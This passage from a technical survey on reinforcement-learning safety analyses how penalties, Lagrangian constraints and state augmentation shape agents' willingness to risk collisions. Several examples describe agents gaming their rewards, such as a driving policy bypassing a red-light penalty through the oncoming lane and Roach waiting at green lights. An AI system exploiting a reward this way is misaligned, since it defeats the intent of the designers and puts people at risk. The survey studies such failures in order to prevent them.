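This reward also fails other checks. It includes shaping terms for staying near the centre of the lane. The red-light penalty applies only when a vehicle crosses a stop line, and the line covers only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy sometimes went around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected. The reward also has no term for giving way to pedestrians. In 64 test scenarios with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk,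 the policy drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

Other recent papers use fixed weights. If a collision ends the trip and only arrivals and collisions count, the number of trips per collision at the indifference point is the collision penalty divided by the arrival reward, plus a half. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) sets both to 1, which gives 1.5 trips. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, which gives one trip. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so even the higher penalty gives only 1.1 trips. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) is the strictest of this group. It sets 200 and −500, which gives three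 trips, or one collision per 30 km even if every trip were 10 km long. Several of these rewards have further terms that would shift the figures, and a safety mechanism outside the reward could make an agent more careful than its reward requires.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the episode continues after a collision, so the formula does not apply. A car that collides once (−0.75) and then reaches its destination (+1) receives a total reward of 0.25, more than a car that stays parked.

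Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, cite the survey and address a different part of it. They mainly criticize shaping, which remains common. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for smooth steering, for keeping a time gap and for each step without a collision. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier system, Roach, sometimes learned to wait at green lights because it was rewarded for standing still at red lights, and the light would soon turn red again. They replaced the sum of shaped terms with the percentage of the route completed, reduced while the car breaks lesser rules such as the speed limit. The total can't exceed 100, so the car gains no reward by waiting.

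A collision in CaRL ends the episode and subtracts 1 from the reward. Crashing halfway therefore earns about 49 and staying parked earns 0, so this reward favors crashing over staying parked, as seven of the nine older ones did. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the agent would not lose reward for starting to drive. Most of the deterrent comes from losing the reward for the rest of the route. A crash at the start earns 101 less than finishing the route would, but a crash near the destination earns little more than 1 less.

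In tests, CaRL still hit other vehicles only about a seventh as often as Roach did, but CaRL had trained on 30 times as much data. CaRL's indifference point is about 1% of the route, or 10 to 20 metres on the test routes, so the reward alone cannot account for a low collision rate, and any assurance that the car is safe has to come from testing.

Benchmarks also weigh violations against each other and against progress, and they disagree on the weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that the CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, another widely used benchmark, has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress. Tuning a policy to score well on nuPlan would therefore encourage it to run red lights.

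## How large a penalty must be, and what a large one does to training

If designers know how likely a violation is and what the agent gains by risking it, they can calculate the penalty that makes the agent refuse. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a long route on which it never meets anyone, or a short cut that earns 2 more but on which it hits somebody with probability q. With a penalty P for a contact, the short cut is worth 2 − qP more than the long route. The robot therefore prefers the long route only if

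$$P > \frac{2}{q}$$

The penalty must exceed 200 if q is 0.01, and 2,000 if q is 0.001. An injury is just as bad in both cases, but the penalty has to be larger when an injury is less likely. No finite penalty therefore rules out every short cut of this kind. Designers who estimate q at 0.01 when it is really 0.005 will set only half the penalty they need.

### The price of a rare penalty

At q = 0.001, a penalty of 2,000 reduces the robot's reward by an average of 2 per trip. The robot loses nothing on about 999 trips in 1,000 and loses 2,000 on the other. The standard deviation of this loss is 2,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 63, much larger than the difference of 2 that matters. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 trips pass without a contact, in which case the short cut looks better by 2.

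Raising the penalty reduces the number of trips the robot needs to learn that the long route is better, but only up to a point. With a penalty of 4,000, the long route is better by 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the return from a short-cut trip is 126. The robot needs about 16,000 trips by the short cut, with some 16 contacts, before the difference reaches two standard errors. Even an enormous penalty reduces this only to about 4,000 trips, because the robot learns about the risk only from the contacts.

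Learning algorithms that give recent experience more weight can also forget a rare event. Suppose a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Its estimate of the short cut's value relative to the long route is 2 until the first contact. With a penalty of 4,000, the contact lowers the estimate to −398. Each clean trip then moves the estimate a tenth of the way back towards 2, and after 51 clean trips the short cut looks better than the long route again. Contacts are about 1,000 trips apart, so the learner overrates the short cut on most of the trips it makes there. Raising the penalty to 40,000 extends the recovery only to 73 trips. A lower learning rate would average over more trips, but it would also slow the rest of the robot's learning.

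A large penalty early in training may make a robot stop moving, because an untrained robot hits people so often. Knox and colleagues therefore proposed raising the penalty gradually.

### When a finite penalty is enough

For some systems, the penalty does not need to be raised beyond a certain size. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems without randomness and distinguishes states where the system has failed from states where it has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failure. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop or turn is in the second group. The remaining states, from which some policy avoids failure forever, form what control theorists call the viability kernel.

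Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty threshold exists if there is an upper bound on how long a system that can no longer avoid failure takes to fail. With any penalty above the threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from all states where that is possible, and earns the most reward that any such policy can. Raising the penalty further preserves this property because it lowers the returns only of policies that fail.

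Their sufficient threshold is roughly the most reward an agent can collect on the way to failure, minus the lowest value of any safe state, all divided by γᵀ, where T is the longest time to failure in steps. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the agent's discounting of a penalty that arrives late. This multiplies the penalty by about 1.7 when γ = 0.99 and T = 50, and by 194 when γ = 0.9 with the same T.

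Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly chosen reward gives it 1 per unit of time while it is falling off, and the penalty applies only when it hits the ground. With their settings for speed, shelf length and discounting, falls lasting 1, 3 and 5 time units need penalties above 4.4, 39 and 295 respectively. A penalty applied as the robot leaves the edge would need to be only about 1. They therefore advise designers to penalise the earlier of two events when it leads inevitably to the later one.

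The other rewards also affect the threshold. In a second example, a simulated satellite must stay at the right distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it gets a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. Rewarding it for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, raises the threshold to 111, because the satellite can then collect reward when it is already bound to fail. Penalising high speeds and thruster use instead makes the threshold 136, because staying safe can then lose the satellite a lot of reward. Correcting the shaping may therefore be easier than raising the penalty.

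### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem does not cover the warehouse short cut, because contacts there are random. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. The theorem also requires a bound on the time to failure, but in smooth continuous models a system just past the point of no return may take arbitrarily long to fail. Finally, the proof assumes exact values for every state. A neural network shares parameters between safe and doomed states, so a large penalty in one place can distort its estimates elsewhere. It is an open question whether some finite penalty still guarantees safety when the values are approximated this way.

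Penalties also work poorly when the specification permits some risk. Suppose it allows one contact per 10,000 deliveries and the short cut carries a risk of one in 1,000. The best permitted policy takes the short cut on one delivery in ten. But the robot will always take it if the penalty is below 2,000 and never take it if the penalty is above 2,000. At exactly 2,000, every proportion gives the same return, so the robot has no reason to choose one in ten. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example with two actions and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks with a non-zero risk limit.

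If every policy carries some risk, a larger penalty can also do harm. Suppose the robot must make a delivery and can choose between a main aisle, with a reward of 10 and a contact probability of 0.001, and a back corridor, with a reward of 2 and a contact probability of 0.0009. Above a penalty of 80,000 it takes the corridor, giving up 8 in reward on every trip to prevent one contact per 10,000 trips. As the penalty grows, the agent minimises the probability of failure and uses the task reward only to choose between equally risky policies. A penalty can therefore produce the least risky policy available, but that policy may still exceed the risk limit, or give up far more reward than the limit requires.

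### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, adopt the least risky policy as their definition of safety. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and they propose a penalty of size

$$P = (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that is larger. R_max and R_min bound the rewards per step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that is certain to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending.

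This has the same form as 2/q. The numerator bounds the reward an agent can gain by taking a risk, and C is the smallest difference in risk for which the penalty must outweigh that gain. In the paper's four-state example, C is 1 when actions always work as intended and 0.2 when they go wrong 40% of the time, which makes the required penalty five times as large, not counting any change in D. At 50%, the choice of action no longer affects the outcome, so C is zero and no penalty can make the agent safer.

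As written, the definition of C gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as two routes round the same obstacle often are. The argument seems to require the smallest non-zero difference instead. A penalty below the formula's value also doesn't always make the optimal policy unsafe, although the paper claims it does. In a one-step choice between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe ending, with rewards between 0 and 1, the formula requires a penalty of 1, but the agent still chooses the goal when the penalty is 0.5. The formula is better read as a worst-case bound. A penalty of that size guarantees safety for any task reward in the given range, but may be far larger than a particular task needs.

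Calculating C and D would mean evaluating every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. If its estimates have ranged from −3 to 1, the penalty is 4. This sets C to 1 at first, but contacts lower the estimates, which raises the next penalty. Suppose the highest value is 1 and the worst state leads to failure 90% of the time. Ignoring other rewards, a penalty of 1 gives that state a value of −0.9, which raises the penalty to 1.9. The next penalty is 2.71, and later ones approach 10. If failure from that state is certain, the penalty grows by 1 each round without limit.

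The researchers first tested the estimated penalty in a small grid with lava next to the starting position. A random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training. The estimated penalty balanced safety and training time well, and it grew when the researchers made the environment more random.

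In a harder task, a simulated robot drove to a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their penalty to TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and two algorithms that limit a separate cost. Over ten runs of each algorithm, their version had a much lower failure rate. The other three took risky routes that earned reward quickly but often ended in a collision, even though the two with a cost limit had it set to zero. The safer agents earned less reward, partly because every movement towards the goal was rewarded. The method treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, so in the researchers' example it can't yet distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby.

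### Penalties on a limit

When the specification limits a measured cost, the shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Let x be the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit, and suppose each unit of excess earns 3 more task reward. With a squared penalty of weight w, the agent maximises

$$3x - w x^2$$

which is highest at x = 3/(2w). The excess is 0.15 for w = 10 and 0.015 for w = 100. It never reaches zero at any finite weight, because the penalty is almost flat near the limit and the first small violation costs next to nothing.

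If the penalty is wx for x above zero and nothing below, even the smallest violation is penalized at w per unit. Any w above 3 makes the agent stop exactly at the limit. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. The threshold in *Safe Value Functions* is finite for a similar reason. An agent either fails or it does not, so no failure is small enough to incur almost no penalty.

The sharp corner at the limit makes training harder. With w = 10, the agent's incentive changes from +3 per unit just inside the limit to −7 just outside, so an algorithm that takes steps of finite size tends to jump back and forth across it. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also notes that P3O, an exact-penalty method, relies on a sufficiently large weight, which can amplify errors in the estimated direction of improvement. Designers must therefore choose between a smooth penalty that always permits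 a small excess and a sharp one that is harder to optimise.

### Searching for a weight

Designers rarely know the quantities in these formulas, so they try several weights. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how well this works for a simulated character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. For each of these three requirements, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained an agent with every combination of weights for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

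| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also performed well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and performed well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and performed well |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 for the marker with 2.0 for lava, and 0.25 with 1.0. Looking at the marker hardly interfered with the task, so its weight mattered little when it was the only requirement. Lava was often in the way, so the right balance was much harder to find. A good combination for all three requirements may lie between the weights that Roy and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search would help, but their 343 training runs are already more than most designers could carry out to set three weights.

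In some tasks no penalty weight works well. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules. The agent has to complete a task without disturbing other patterns, and a penalty of weight λ applies to these side effects.

When the task was to remove patterns, changing λ made little difference as long as it was small. As λ rose above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to near zero only after performance had collapsed. At intermediate values, both performance and safety were poor. An agent that switches from "always" to "never" at a threshold would show this kind of jump, though the tests do not establish that as the cause.

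Creating patterns was harder, and an agent could get moderately high rewards or few side effects, but not both. The score used to compare agents gave up to 100 points for rewards and speed, then subtracted 200 times the side effects. An agent that did nothing would have scored zero, and every trained agent scored lower than that.

A third task required agents to reach an exit past fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but the agents did not reliably learn to go through the yellow patterns and avoid the green at any penalty weight. The penalty already differed between the two, since disturbances to the yellow patterns soon disappeared. The agents apparently failed to learn which cells were fragile, even with larger penalties.

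### Slower training, and one case of faster training

A large penalty can slow training even when it does not change what is optimal. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost whenever it left a cylinder around the direct path to the ball, and the algorithm kept the total cost below a limit. The researchers varied the cost per violation and scaled the limit with it, so that a cost of 0.1 with a limit of 2.5 allowed as many violations as a cost of 10 with a limit of 250. Higher costs slowed training but had little effect on how violations fell. The costs were part of a constraint, not the reward, so the experiment shows an effect of numerical scale but does not directly test a reward penalty.

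Penalties can also fail to prevent violations that happen often. In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move as fast as possible within limits on position and speed. One version of the reward fell gradually once a joint passed half its limit. Another was zero whenever a joint broke a limit. They compared both with a method that calculates the range of safe accelerations at each decision and restricts the network to that range. They ran 1,000 five-second episodes for each setting.

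| Method | Average speed, 240 decisions per second | Episodes with a violation | Average speed, 20 decisions per second | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe accelerations only | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Gradual reduction | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Zero reward | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

Speeds are given as shares of the maximum. The gradual reduction made the arm much slower and still allowed violations. The zero-reward version is a weak test of penalties, though, because a violation subtracted nothing. At 240 decisions per second, breaking a limit for one step only lost the reward for that step, out of 1,200 steps. A larger penalty would probably have prevented more violations, but only restricting the accelerations ruled them out by design.

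In contrast, penalising violations sped up learning in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020). A simulated arm had to push a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. It received a reward of 200 for finishing and −10 for a safety violation such as pressing too hard, which counted as a collision and ended the episode. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained eight versions of the controller, three times each, with and without the penalty.

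Collisions during training fell in all eight versions, by between 1% and 53% (from an average of 392 per session to 183). One version reached a total reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty and 20,000 without it. This improvement is probably real, because the same behaviour scores at least as high without the penalty, so the comparison favours training without it.

The penalty here was only a twentieth of the reward for success, but the arm collided hundreds of times in each session, so it had many chances to learn from the penalty. Avoiding collisions was also part of finishing the task. Neither condition holds for the warehouse short cut.

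### Penalties that change during training

Designers can raise a penalty on a fixed schedule, but several algorithms adjust it in response to the agent's behaviour. ROSARL's estimate of the penalty can only increase. Other algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that they raise or lower until the cost meets its limit.

Such weights can become very large if the agent takes a long time to discover the required behaviour. Roy and colleagues found that this leads to very large policy updates and destabilises learning. They therefore scale the weights of the task and all the requirements to add up to 1. For example, a task weight of 1 and a penalty weight of 2,000 become 1/2,001 and 2,000/2,001. This limits the size of the updates without changing the ranking of policies, but the task then has almost no influence on the updates. To address this, they add success at the task itself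 as a further requirement, which can gain weight like the others.

CSPO (Belouadah et al., 2026) addresses the delay before a multiplier responds. While a policy exceeds its limit, CSPO adds a squared penalty that grows with the excess. This penalty is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the cost, because a strong correction there would overshoot. On its own, the squared penalty would permit a small excess. The multiplier supplies the remaining pressure at the limit, so the squared penalty can keep a moderate weight.

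Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks with an average cost limit of 25 per episode, using five training runs per task. CSPO's average cost stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. On each of the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest return of any method within the limit. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, another method within the limit had a return of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

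EPO, an earlier method in which a separate network sets the penalty, stayed within the cost limit on eight tasks. On four of the five locomotion tasks it used about half of the permitted cost, and on three of those four it earned less reward than CSPO. All these tasks allow frequent small violations, so the results are weak evidence of how well adaptive penalties would work for a contact that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

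CSPO also has a setting for the strength of its correction, which Belouadah and colleagues fixed at 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. They propose an alternative that needs no tuning for each task, which is to divide the excess cost by the limit and cap the result at 1. An average cost of 30 against a limit of 25 would then give a strength of 0.2.

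## Penalties compared with constraints

A penalty fixes how much reward a violation costs the agent, while a constraint fixes how much violation the designers accept. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost per episode. With a limit d, the constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets a limit on each cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace CMDPs back to work from 1983 and argue that constraints are the best way to capture behaviour that designers want to rule out as unsafe. Constraints are also practical because designers can take a limit straight from the specification. The delivery vehicle's requirement of at most one collision in ten missions becomes d = 0.1, but it does not give designers a penalty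 weight.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method solves a CMDP by repeatedly changing a penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

1. Train the policy with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above d, or lower it (but not below zero) if the cost is below d.
4. Go back to step 1.

With a step size η, the third step is

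$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". In practice, algorithms usually train the policy only briefly between changes to λ.

A small example shows how a constraint differs from a fixed penalty. An agent chooses once between a risky action, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, which has a reward and cost of 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected return and cost are both p, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.3.

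With a fixed penalty λ, the expected return is p(1 − λ). As with the warehouse short cut in the previous section, the agent switches from always taking the risk to never taking it as the penalty increases. Here the switch happens at λ = 1, and no fixed penalty makes the wanted policy the only optimal one.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier would be enough. For any fixed reward, some optimal policy is deterministic. If every deterministic policy is worse than the wanted one, as is the case here, no fixed reward can make the wanted policy the only optimum.

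The table shows the Lagrangian method with η = 0.6 and λ starting at 0. In every round, the agent learns the best response to the current λ.

| Round | λ | Agent's choice | Cost | Next λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | risky | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.42 | risky | 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.84 | risky | 1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.26 | safe | 0 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.08 | safe | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.90 | risky | 1 | 1.32 |
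| 7 | 1.32 | safe | 0 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 1.14 | safe | 0 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.96 | risky | 1 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.38 | safe | 0 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 1.20 | safe | 0 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 1.02 | safe | 0 | 0.84 |

Round 13 is the same as round 3, so the agent repeats a ten-round cycle and takes the risky action in three rounds of each cycle. On average it does exactly what the designers want, but no single round produces the policy they want. If they stop training after round 9, they get an agent that always takes the risk, and if they stop after round 10, they get one that never does.

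Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. If some policy meets every limit with a margin, the behaviour generated by the changing multiplier meets the limits in the long run and earns close to the best permitted reward. But the designers can't stop at some round and keep that round's policy, so the paper makes λ part of the state and keeps updating it after training. In the example, the agent would continue the cycle. The system then has to measure costs in use, and a warehouse robot would become more careful after hitting someone and less careful during a period without accidents. Few people would call that safe, even though it satisfies a limit on the average cost.

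In one example, an agent patrols two regions with a base between them. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From a region it can stay or return to base, but from the base it must move to a region. Choosing between the available moves by a fair coin meets the requirement. Designers could try to get this behavior with a reward of 1 at the base and a weight for each region. If both weights are 1, all policies earn the same reward. If the weights are equal but smaller, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If they are equal but larger, it stays in one region forever, and if they are unequal, it ignores the region with the lower weight.

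### Oscillating multipliers

Another remedy is to change the policy in small steps and let λ react quickly. If p drifts up to 0.31, λ rises above 1 before p moves much further, and this pushes p back down. Szepesvári simulated a case almost identical to the one above, with a target of 0.5. The probability settled at 0.5 when λ changed faster than the policy, and swung between 0 and 1 when λ changed more slowly. According to the essay, nearly all published methods that used two speeds had λ change more slowly than the policy. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof for the version with the faster λ either, and found its slow convergence worrying in such a simple problem.

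Later work treats oscillation as a control problem. Stooke and colleagues (2020) applied PID control, a standard technique, by adding terms that respond to the current excess cost and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and shows that the basic and PID updates have the form of special cases of its own update. All of its experiments were in simulation.

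Some requirements apply in every state, so researchers have also trained networks that output a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes oscillation worse. A network generalises between similar states, so a high multiplier at a hazard can also raise the multipliers of safe states nearby. The paper's method adds a term that responds to violations immediately, before the multipliers adjust.

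CSPO, introduced in the previous section, does something similar for a single limit by adding a squared penalty on the excess. In the small example, suppose this penalty is 5(p − 0.3)² above the limit. At λ = 0.9 the agent maximises

$$p - 0.9\,p - 5\,(p - 0.3)^2$$

and chooses p = 0.31, whereas without the squared term it would choose 1. If λ overshoots 1, however, the agent still drops to p = 0, because the squared penalty applies only above the limit.

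Unlike an ordinary reward, this squared term depends on the policy's average cost, which the algorithm has to estimate from many episodes rather than from a single step. The exact penalties in the previous section could stop an agent precisely at a limit because they also depended on the policy's overall cost and applied to the excess. The fixed penalty in the 30% example applies instead to each risky action.

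### When a fixed penalty is enough

If the requirement is "never", the limit is 0 and any penalty above 1 produces the right policy, so the 30% example does not show that penalties fail in general.

A fixed penalty can also work when the permitted risk is above zero, as long as the agent can adjust its behaviour gradually. Suppose a vehicle earns a reward equal to its speed v and has a cost of v². If the cost is limited to 0.3, the best speed is √0.3 ≈ 0.55. With a fixed penalty λ, the vehicle maximises v − λv², which is highest at v = 1/(2λ), so λ ≈ 0.91 gives that speed. The designers still have to find this value of λ, and the Lagrangian method is one way to do so.

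Designers may not want an agent that randomises its decisions, because, as Szepesvári notes, this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable or explain what happened, for instance in autonomous driving. If the agent in the small example may not randomise, the best permitted policy is never to take the risk, and a penalty above 1 is again enough. In larger problems, though, ruling out randomisation makes it NP-hard even to find out whether any policy without memory meets the limits.

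Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's textbook on CMDPs that, with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. A robot with thousands of states and one limit may therefore need to randomise in only one of them.

### Can one number express every goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The five axioms that, according to Bowling and colleagues, the designer's preferences must obey are:

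- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience.

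The 30% example violates independence. The safe action is preferred to the risky one because always taking the risk exceeds the limit. But mixing each with an 80% chance of acting safely reverses the preference. The first mixture is always safe and earns 0, while the second has a 20% risk, which is within the limit, and earns 0.2.

It violates continuity too. The 30% policy is better than always acting safely, which is better than always taking the risk. But any gamble between the 30% policy and certain risk exceeds the limit, however small the chance of certain risk, so it is worse than acting safely. No gamble is exactly as good. (Bowling and colleagues give their own examples for both axioms. The one for continuity relies on an outcome they call infeasible, although by their own table it meets the limit.)

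A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the designer's preferences are at fault. If somebody gets hurt, the injury is no less serious because the agent had only a 20% chance of taking the risk. This seems right for a single decision about one person's safety. But a regulator who limits accidents across a fleet is concerned with the total, and the value of one more risk can reasonably depend on how many the fleet has already taken, which a reward based only on the latest step can't reflect.

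Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found other goals that such a reward cannot express. Suppose a robot must leave a building by a different door from the one it entered, and its state does not record which door that was. It could enter at the front and leave at the back, or the reverse. A reward that makes both plans optimal must make the two doors equally good for entering and for leaving, so using the front door both times is also optimal. The 30% policy fails in the same way, because it can be optimal only if both actions are, and then every mixture of them is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues report that a follow-up paper solved the door problem by adding information to the state. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that determine whether a reward can express a given task and construct the reward if it can.

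Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study goals that depend on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action, such as exploring all states evenly, matching an expert's behaviour or respecting a limit on cost. They prove that no fixed reward can express some of these goals, for the same reason as in Szepesvári's essay. But they show that an ordinary learning algorithm can achieve them if a second algorithm keeps changing the reward. The average of the policies converges to the solution, and the error can shrink in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds.

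In the table above, for example, the agent takes the risky action in 5 of the first 12 rounds (42%) and in 32 of the first 102 (31%). One number per step is therefore enough for the learner, as long as that number changes between rounds. The program that changes it still has to measure the cost separately.

### Putting the budget in the state

Designers can also keep a single reward by improving it instead of adding a second signal. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state, like the step counter described earlier for the delivery vehicle, and penalises the agent when this cost exceeds the limit.

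Suppose the agent makes ten choices per episode and may take at most three risks. It sees how many it has taken, and each risk after the third carries a penalty of 10. The best policy takes exactly three risks per episode. A fixed reward now produces the 30% rate without randomness.

This is stricter than the original limit, which applied to the average. The original limit let the agent take six risks in one episode, when they were worth a lot, and none in the next. The stricter version is correct when the limit applies to each mission, as it does for the delivery vehicle. The designers still need to define the cost and the limit, and the second signal is now part of the state.

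The penalty can even be infinite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues (2022) in which the reward becomes −∞ once the agent has exceeded its budget, to rule out violations altogether instead of limiting their average. The 2026 paper uses a bounded term instead, to make it possible to prove how much reward and safety the agent loses while learning. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, an infinite penalty also makes every expected return −∞, so careful and reckless policies score the same.

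Szepesvári argues that constrained problems differ from single-reward problems and that combining the rewards is usually not enough to solve them. But the methods that do solve them use single-reward algorithms as components, so the essay recommends understanding the simpler, single-reward problem first.

### A limit on the average and a strict prohibition

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that CMDP methods limit only the expected total cost. With a limit of 25, a policy that has a cost of 25 in every episode satisfies the constraint, and so does one that has no cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the other.

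The 2023 paper on state augmentation covers two alternatives to limiting average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%. For the second policy, that average is 2,500, far above 25. Both constraints require enough data about rare episodes to estimate their frequency or severity.

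Rao and colleagues aim to keep the agent safe at all times. Their agent learns a safety value for each action, which reflects how close its current policy will later bring it to failure. It maximises, roughly, the lower of this safety value and its expected task reward, so extra task reward can't make up for a low safety value.

Under certain assumptions, the method provably converges in problems with finitely many states, and the policy it learns keeps the agent safe whenever it starts in a state where that is possible. With neural networks, the reported result is near-zero violations in tests, which is weaker than this guarantee. The method compares a distance from failure with a sum of task rewards, so designers have to scale one to match the other. The scale affects where the agent switches from pursuing the task to avoiding failure.

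### What designers still have to get right

A constraint works only as well as its cost function. If the warehouse robot's cost function counts contacts, brushing a sleeve and crushing a foot both count as 1. If it counts only contacts that the bumper detects, hitting someone with the robot's arm adds nothing to the total. Weighting injuries by severity requires the designer to set exchange rates between harms, as in a weighted sum, but not between harm and task reward.

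Discounting can also distort the limit. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, define a policy's cost as a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, whereas a specification that limits violations per episode counts them equally.

A constraint also does not fix a bad reward, because the agent still chooses among the permitted policies by their return. The robot that earned 0.1 per step in an earlier example could loiter for 100 steps without touching anything, so no limit on collisions would make it drive to the goal.

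The limit must also be achievable. If every action in the small example had a cost of at least 0.5, λ would rise by at least 0.2η every round, without end. The task reward would soon have almost no influence on the policy, which would still exceed the limit.

Finally, a limit on the trained policy doesn't apply to training itself. Zhang and colleagues note that two earlier multiplier methods could not guarantee that agents respected the limit while learning. Their own method, FOCOPS, starts each update from a policy within the limit and looks for the best new policy nearby. For a limit b, the ideal update satisfies

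$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ limits how much the policy can change and ε reflects how much the new policy's choices can alter the expected cost from any one state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 198. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. The actual excess may be far smaller, but the designers have to measure it.

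### Benchmark results

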